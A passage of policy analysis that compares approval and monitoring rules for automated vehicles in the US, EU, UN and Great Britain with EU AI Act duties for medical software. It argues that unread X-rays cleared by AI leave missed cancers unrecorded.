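| US federal exemption: granted to Zoox in July 2026 | A case for exempting the vehicle from equipment standards | None for the driving software | A limit on the number of vehicles | Report crashes and meet the exemption's conditions |
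| EU driving rules: in force, amended in March 2026 | Safety management, scenarios and test results | A competently and carefully driven car | The stated operating domain; a cap on small series | Report data from use |
| UN driving rules: adopted in June 2026 | A safety case, audits and several kinds of test | A competent and careful driver | The stated operating domain | Monitor, record and report |
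| Great Britain: Act passed, principles in draft | Vehicle approval, then a test of safe and legal driving | A careful and competent driver | No "disproportionate" rise in risk for any group of road users | Government reports yearly and can impose sanctions |
| EU AI Act: medical device duties not yet in force | Documents on risks, data and accuracy | None | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate | Human oversight and monitoring |

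Britain's draft comes closest to protecting every group, but it does not require statistical proof for each one. Such proof would be hard to get before launch, because even a car that is better for every group will often fail at least one of many separate tests.

Several of the driving rules therefore accept weaker evidence at the start and rely on monitoring to correct mistakes. That works less well for X-rays that nobody reads, because missed disease leaves no record. Neither the FDA nor the EU has a general rule requiring hospitals to re-read a random sample of cleared films, so a hospital could follow the approval rules and still not know how many cancers its software misses.
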